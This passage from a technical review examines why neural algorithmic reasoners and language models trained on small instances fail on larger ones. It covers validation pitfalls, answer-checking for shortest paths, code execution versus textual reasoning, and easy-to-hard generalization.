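| Bridges | Almost perfect | From about 30% to over 90% | Length of training |

On matrix chain multiplication, a user cannot tell from the validation score whether a network will score 60% or 80% on large instances. Longer training helped on the bridge-finding task but is not a general solution. Mahdavi and colleagues found that on some tasks, networks with better scores on small inputs did worse on large ones.

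They examined three of the matrix chain networks more closely by mixing their weights. For networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the mixed network has weights

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the first network gradually turns into the second. For one pair, accuracy on small inputs and accuracy on large inputs moved in opposite directions over the first half of the path, which suggests that they depend on different properties of the weights. That pair also had the larger difference in accuracy on large inputs, yet the smallest drop between the two networks on small inputs. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that validation accuracy at the training size is unsuitable for choosing a model.

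A bigger validation set would help with only part of the problem. The standard set has 32 graphs of 16 nodes each, or 512 pointers on a task with one pointer per node. If errors were independent, a network that gets 0.58% of pointers wrong would still have a 5% chance of getting all 512 right. That network would get only 69% of 64-node graphs entirely right, even if its error rate didn't rise with graph size.

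Testing on more small graphs would detect rarer errors, but not faults that appear only on large graphs. The breadth-first search networks with premature floods, for example, had fitted every training hint. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this underspecification, a term they take from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Both a correct rule and a faulty one fit the training data, and which one a network learned depended on the random seed and the training procedure.

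A user without large labels can still compare several networks on the large instances. Wherever two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ must satisfy

$$e_A + e_B \ge d$$

where $d$ is the share of outputs on which they differ. Two matrix chain networks that score 60% and 80% on the same inputs must disagree on at least 20% of the outputs, which would warn the user without any labels. Mohsenvand used disagreement of this kind to choose new training graphs, but using it as a warning in deployment is an inference from the record. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because networks that share a shortcut can all give the same wrong answer.

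Another inferred remedy is to solve some medium-sized instances exactly and keep them out of training. Scores on these instances could help choose between networks that are all perfect at 16 nodes. But a good score at 32 or 64 nodes would not guarantee a good one at 1,600, since some faults appear only after many steps.

### Why the two accuracies are not on a line

In image classification, researchers have often found a roughly linear relation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on images from a new source:

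$$\text{accuracy on new images} \approx a + b \times \text{accuracy on familiar images}$$

When image classifiers' accuracy on new images rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar ones, the classifier that does best on familiar images usually also does best on new ones. Mahdavi and colleagues looked for the same relation on four CLRS-30 tasks by plotting accuracy on small instances against accuracy on larger ones at many points during training. They found either no linear relation or one with a slope far from one.

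Saturation is one reason accuracy on small inputs may not predict accuracy on large ones. If every network scores 100% on small inputs, those scores can't be used to predict which networks will do better on large ones.

Mahdavi and colleagues also point out that a photograph from a new camera still shows the same kinds of object, with many of the same visual features, whereas the labels for different sizes of an algorithmic task share only the algorithm that produced them. The answer on a small graph need not even be part of the answer on a larger graph that contains it. In depth-first search on a ring, for example, removing a node can reverse all the other pointers, just as removing an edge can.

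For the same reason, methods that make image classifiers more robust often fail on algorithms. One method, Mixup, averages two inputs and trains the network to output the average of their answers. In sorting, for example, the average of [1, 5] and [4, 2] is [2.5, 3.5], which is already in order. But Mixup would train the network to output [1.5, 4.5], the average of the sorted lists [1, 5] and [2, 4].

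Another possible explanation, inferred from the experiments on size, is that small instances contain no example of the situation that causes the error, such as a long search or a node with many neighbours. A network can then have a serious fault that never affects its validation score. By contrast, an image classifier's mistakes on familiar images give some warning of its mistakes on new ones if the familiar images include milder versions of the same difficulties.

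### Checking the answer instead of the model

Suppose that all edges in a graph have positive lengths, and that a network has given each node a parent on its supposed shortest path from the source $s$. A user can check the answer without knowing anything about the network:

1. Follow the pointers. Each must run along an edge, and each chain of pointers must lead back to the source without looping.
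2. Add up the edge lengths along the pointers. With $\pi(v)$ as the parent of $v$ and $w(u,v)$ as the length of an edge, this gives $d(s) = 0$ and $d(v) = d(\pi(v)) + w(\pi(v), v)$.
3. Test every edge, in both directions if the graph is undirected, to see whether it offers a shorter route. The answer passes if $d(v) \le d(u) + w(u,v)$ for all of them.

If some nodes are unreachable, the user must also confirm that no edge leads to them from a reached node.

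An answer that passes is correct on a graph of any size. Each $d(v)$ is the length of a real route, so it cannot be less than the shortest distance. It cannot be more either. Take any route $s = v_0, v_1, \dots, v_k = v$ and apply the third test to its edges one after another:

$$d(v) \le d(v_{k-1}) + w(v_{k-1}, v_k) \le \dots \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(v_{i-1}, v_i)$$

No route to $v$ is therefore shorter than $d(v)$.

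For example, suppose the five-node graph from the first section has lengths 2 for edge 1–2, 1 for 1–3, 3 for 2–4, 2 for 3–4 and 1 for 4–5, with node 1 as the source. The correct parent of node 4 is node 3. If the network chooses node 2 instead and gets every other pointer right, the tests in the direction away from the source give the results in the table. All the tests in the other direction pass.

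| Edge | Network's answer: distance so far, and via this edge | Correct answer: distance so far, and via this edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 and 2, passes | 2 and 2, passes |
| 1 to 3 | 1 and 1, passes | 1 and 1, passes |
| 2 to 4 | 5 and 5, passes | 3 and 5, passes |
| 3 to 4 | 5 and 3, **fails** | 3 and 3, passes |
| 4 to 5 | 6 and 6, passes | 4 and 4, passes |

One wrong pointer causes one failed test, which identifies the shorter route. The check accepts any valid set of shortest paths, even one that breaks ties differently from the benchmark.

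Edge lengths must be positive if the network outputs distances without pointers. The user then has to find, for each node $v$ other than the source, a neighbour $u$ with $d(v) = d(u) + w(u,v)$. Because the edge has positive length, $u$ has a smaller distance than $v$, so following such neighbours always leads back to the source. If edges could have length zero, a group of nodes joined by them could all have the same wrong distance and still satisfy the equation through one another.

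Bellman-Ford can start from the distances in a rejected answer instead of from infinity. These distances are the lengths of real routes, so they are never too short, and the algorithm will still reach the correct ones, perhaps in only a few rounds if most were already right. Nodes whose pointers loop would start at infinity as usual.

### Tasks with and without cheap checks

An answer that passes a check is guaranteed to be correct, but checking doesn't make the model produce more correct answers. The SALSA-CLRS baselines got no 800-node graph entirely right on Dijkstra's algorithm, so a check would reject all their answers at that size, except any that differed from the reference only by choosing an equally short path. An exact algorithm would then have to solve the rejected graphs.

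Let $C_{\text{net}}$, $C_{\text{check}}$ and $C_{\text{exact}}$ be the costs of running the network, checking its answer and solving the problem exactly, and let $a$ be the share of answers that pass. Using the network first saves computation only if

$$C_{\text{net}} + C_{\text{check}} < a\, C_{\text{exact}}$$

This is hard to achieve on shortest paths, because Dijkstra's algorithm takes little more computation than the check. The network is more likely to be worthwhile when solving takes much more computation than checking. The next table compares the two for several tasks, based on the standard algorithms, not on experiments with neural reasoners.

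| Task | How to check an answer | Cost compared with solving |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Add up the distances and test every edge | Slightly lower |
| Sorting | Follow the pointers through every element once and confirm that the values never decrease | Lower |
| Topological sort | Confirm that every edge leads forward in the order | About the same |
| Minimum | Compare the chosen element with all the others | The same |
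| Bridges | Confirm that removing each marked edge disconnects the graph and that each unmarked edge lies on a cycle | About the same |
| Matrix chain multiplication | Compare each chosen split with every alternative | About the same as the textbook algorithm |
| Satisfiability | Confirm that the proposed values meet every condition | Far lower on hard instances |
| Minimum vertex cover | Confirm that every edge has a chosen end, and that no smaller cover exists | Low for the first part, with no known fast method for the second |

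Checking the answers on the bridge-finding task would have revealed the errors of the network that failed on almost every pair of two-community graphs. But the network only marks edges as bridges and gives no evidence for its marks, so checking them would take the user about as much work as running the exact algorithm.

Satisfiability is a more promising case because a program can check a proposed answer in one pass through the problem's list of conditions. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that all the conditions hold. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) tested graph networks on satisfiability and on graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes must have different colours. The largest training instances had 256 variables. On the easier versions of both problems, the networks did well at that size but worse at 1,024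 variables. On the harder versions, their performance fell quickly, and classical algorithms were the most competitive.

Proposed solutions are easy to check, so wrong ones can be rejected. The loss of accuracy on larger instances therefore means that more of them remain unsolved. However, a network's failure to find a satisfying assignment does not prove that none exists, so the check can confirm that an instance is satisfiable but not that it is unsatisfiable.

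There is also a quick way to check that a vertex cover is valid, but not that it is the smallest possible. A user can sometimes bound the error by finding a set of edges, no two of which share a node. Any cover needs a different node for each of these edges, so if there are 50 of them, every cover has at least 50 nodes. If the network found a cover of 60 nodes, it would be at most 20% larger than the smallest.

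That bound can be loose. A graph with 1,000 nodes has at most 500 edges with no nodes in common, but the smallest covers of the Erdős–Rényi test graphs in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* contained 80% of the nodes on average. If the smallest cover of the 1,000-node graph had 800 nodes, the bound could not rule out that this cover is 60% too large.

If exact solutions take a lot of compute but are possible, the user can solve a random sample of large instances and compare the network's answers. If the network is right on all 300 instances in a sample, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, as long as future instances come from the same source. If even a sample would take too much compute, the user has to rely on evidence about the network itself, such as a proof, an audit of its input ranges or tests on deep and dense graphs from an easier task.

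### Language models on the same algorithms

Language models that carry out these algorithms in text have done worse than graph networks. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the thirty CLRS tasks into text. For insertion sort, the model receives a list, writes it out after each insertion and then gives the sorted list. To keep the text short, each example usually shows only the variable that becomes the final answer, not the algorithm's full state.

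The benchmark's designers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on all thirty tasks at selected sizes. They tested it, without the ability to run code, on 625 new examples of each size, up to 64 elements or the largest size that fit in its input. Random position labels improved its accuracy on larger inputs, but the benefit soon faded. The paper concludes that language models "barely extrapolate at all", while graph networks trained on many tasks easily handle inputs four times larger than those in training.

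The difference in scoring exaggerates that contrast. CLRS-Text counts an answer as correct only if the whole final array matches, whereas graph networks get credit for each correct element.

The paper suggests that generating one token (a word or part of a word) at a time may be the cause, since a graph network can predict many parts of an answer at once. It also argues that a robust reasoner should express low confidence, or decline to answer, when an input is very different from its training data. Training models to follow instructions discourages this, because it teaches them to always attempt an answer.

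### Reasoning without words

Later work tested latent reasoning, in which a transformer does more of its computation in internal vectors instead of writing out every step. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* used networks of arithmetic formulas. Some variables have given values, and the others are computed from them, as in $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$. All results are remainders after division by 23, and an answer counts as correct only if every variable is right.

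The models were trained on problems with at most 32 variables. Those that wrote out their steps (chain of thought) were almost perfect at the training sizes, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 40 variables. Models that answered without intermediate steps failed even at the training sizes, except on the smallest problems.

The latent version applies the same transformer block repeatedly, and each pass should calculate the variables one layer deeper in the network of formulas. When trained with targets for every pass, it generalized better than chain of thought, but its accuracy slowly declined as the problems grew. Converting the vectors to discrete values after each pass reduced the decline. Also training the model to correct deliberately introduced errors made its accuracy almost perfect on problems with up to 128 variables.

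This agrees with the results for discrete graph reasoners, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose language model would behave the same way. The models tested were small transformers trained from scratch on one task, with step-by-step targets and a number of passes that grew with the problem's depth.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared written and latent reasoning in models trained on problems of depth 3 to 6 and tested on depths 7 to 12. Two latent models and one with extra "pause" positions for computation were close to perfect at the training depths, and chain of thought also did well. At greater depths, the latent models had the highest accuracy and chain of thought had the lowest. As on CLRS-30, accuracy within the training range poorly predicted which model would generalize.

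Detailed supervision doesn't by itself make answers on larger instances trustworthy. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained models on full solutions to puzzles of size 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. It found that success depended heavily on the structure of the puzzle rather than on the scale of the model.

### Writing a program instead

A language model can also write a program to carry out the steps instead of doing them itself. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024) gave CLRS problems to GPT-4 with a code interpreter. GPT-4 beat the best results they had for specialised graph networks on 24 of the 30 tasks. They warn that this result may not show generalization, because descriptions and implementations of these textbook algorithms are almost certainly in GPT-4's training data.

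*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. A model either reasoned in ordinary language, wrote a program and worked through it in text, or wrote a program that Python ran. The last two methods used the same program. The main experiment covered 40 tasks, 1,113 problems and six models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

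| Tasks or model | Reasoning in language | Working through code in text | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tasks, six models | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| 6 NP-hard tasks | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| 16 tasks that take time proportional to $n^2$ | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| 4 tasks that take time proportional to $n$ | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 tasks that take time proportional to $n \log n$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
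| GPT-5.4, subset of problems | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, subset of problems | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |

Writing code made no measurable difference in the main experiment unless Python ran it. In 33.1% of cases, the executed program gave the right answer and the model's own simulation failed, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. Accuracy with executed code also stayed much higher as the problems grew. Tong and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from reliable execution.

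The results for the two stronger models are less clear. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 cover only 330, 158 and 138 of the subset's 350 problems for the three methods. If every missing answer counted as wrong, its scores would be about 50%, 33% and 31%, which reverses the order. For GPT-5.4, running the code would still come first, at 50%.

Running a program also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. About 70% of the failures were wrong answers, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Tong and colleagues suggest that the mistake often lies in the program's specification. The $n \log n$ tasks are probably an example. They include sorting, which takes one line of Python, yet the models scored zero. The programs may have solved the problem but returned the answer in the wrong form.

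A program is easier to trust on large instances than a learned processor. A person can read the program to check whether it implements the right algorithm, and if it does, its steps don't become less accurate as the input grows. This argument is an inference, and it applies only to problems that someone can state precisely enough to program.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

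Many questions that people want language models to answer cannot be solved by an exact program or checked easily. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) studies how to train models for hard questions that people cannot label reliably, which researchers call the scalable oversight problem. Its results are more encouraging than those on algorithm tasks. Models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on easy questions, often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics.

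*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported more mixed results. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fine-tuned on only easy or only hard problems got worse at the other kind. Training on both gave the highest accuracy over the whole test set.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, and estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question from

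$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher. Kordi and colleagues divided each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

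Training usually helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions, and helped less as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes made a model worse. For example, models trained on the easiest group of questions in one broad knowledge test did well on neighbouring groups but poorly on questions of medium difficulty and above. The pattern held for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

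Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overestimated generalization because they relied mainly on human judgements of difficulty. Measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps correlated weakly or not at all with difficulty for models on most question sets. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one set of mathematics problems, and several were negative. Questions that people call hard can therefore include many that are easy for models.

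The algorithm experiments don't have this problem, because the number of nodes in a graph is an objective measure. But size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a larger graph doesn't always need a longer search.

Pretraining also makes results for language models hard to compare with those for neural algorithmic reasoners. A neural algorithmic reasoner usually starts from random weights and learns the task entirely from small instances. A language model may have seen similar hard questions before, and training on easy ones may mainly show it what sort of answer to give. If so, its success on hard questions is weak evidence that it can go beyond its training. But its broader experience could also protect it from failures that are common in networks trained on a few thousand small graphs.

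Grading differs as well. An exact program can grade a 64-node answer as reliably as a 16-node one, but people may make more mistakes when they grade hard questions. Suppose a grader judges a share $e$ of answers wrongly, whether or not the answers are correct. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With a 10% grading error rate, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would appear to score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so noisy grades can make training on easy questions look closer to training on hard ones than it is. Graders can also reject good answers, as happened when GPT-4 used a more efficient method for task scheduling than the one the benchmark required.

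A trained model could grade the answers instead. According to Kordi and colleagues, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that reward models, which score answers, can generalize to harder problems even when the models that write the answers do not. But a reward model trained on easy problems is also extrapolating when it grades hard ones, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. The shortest-path check avoids this risk because its proof covers graphs of every size.
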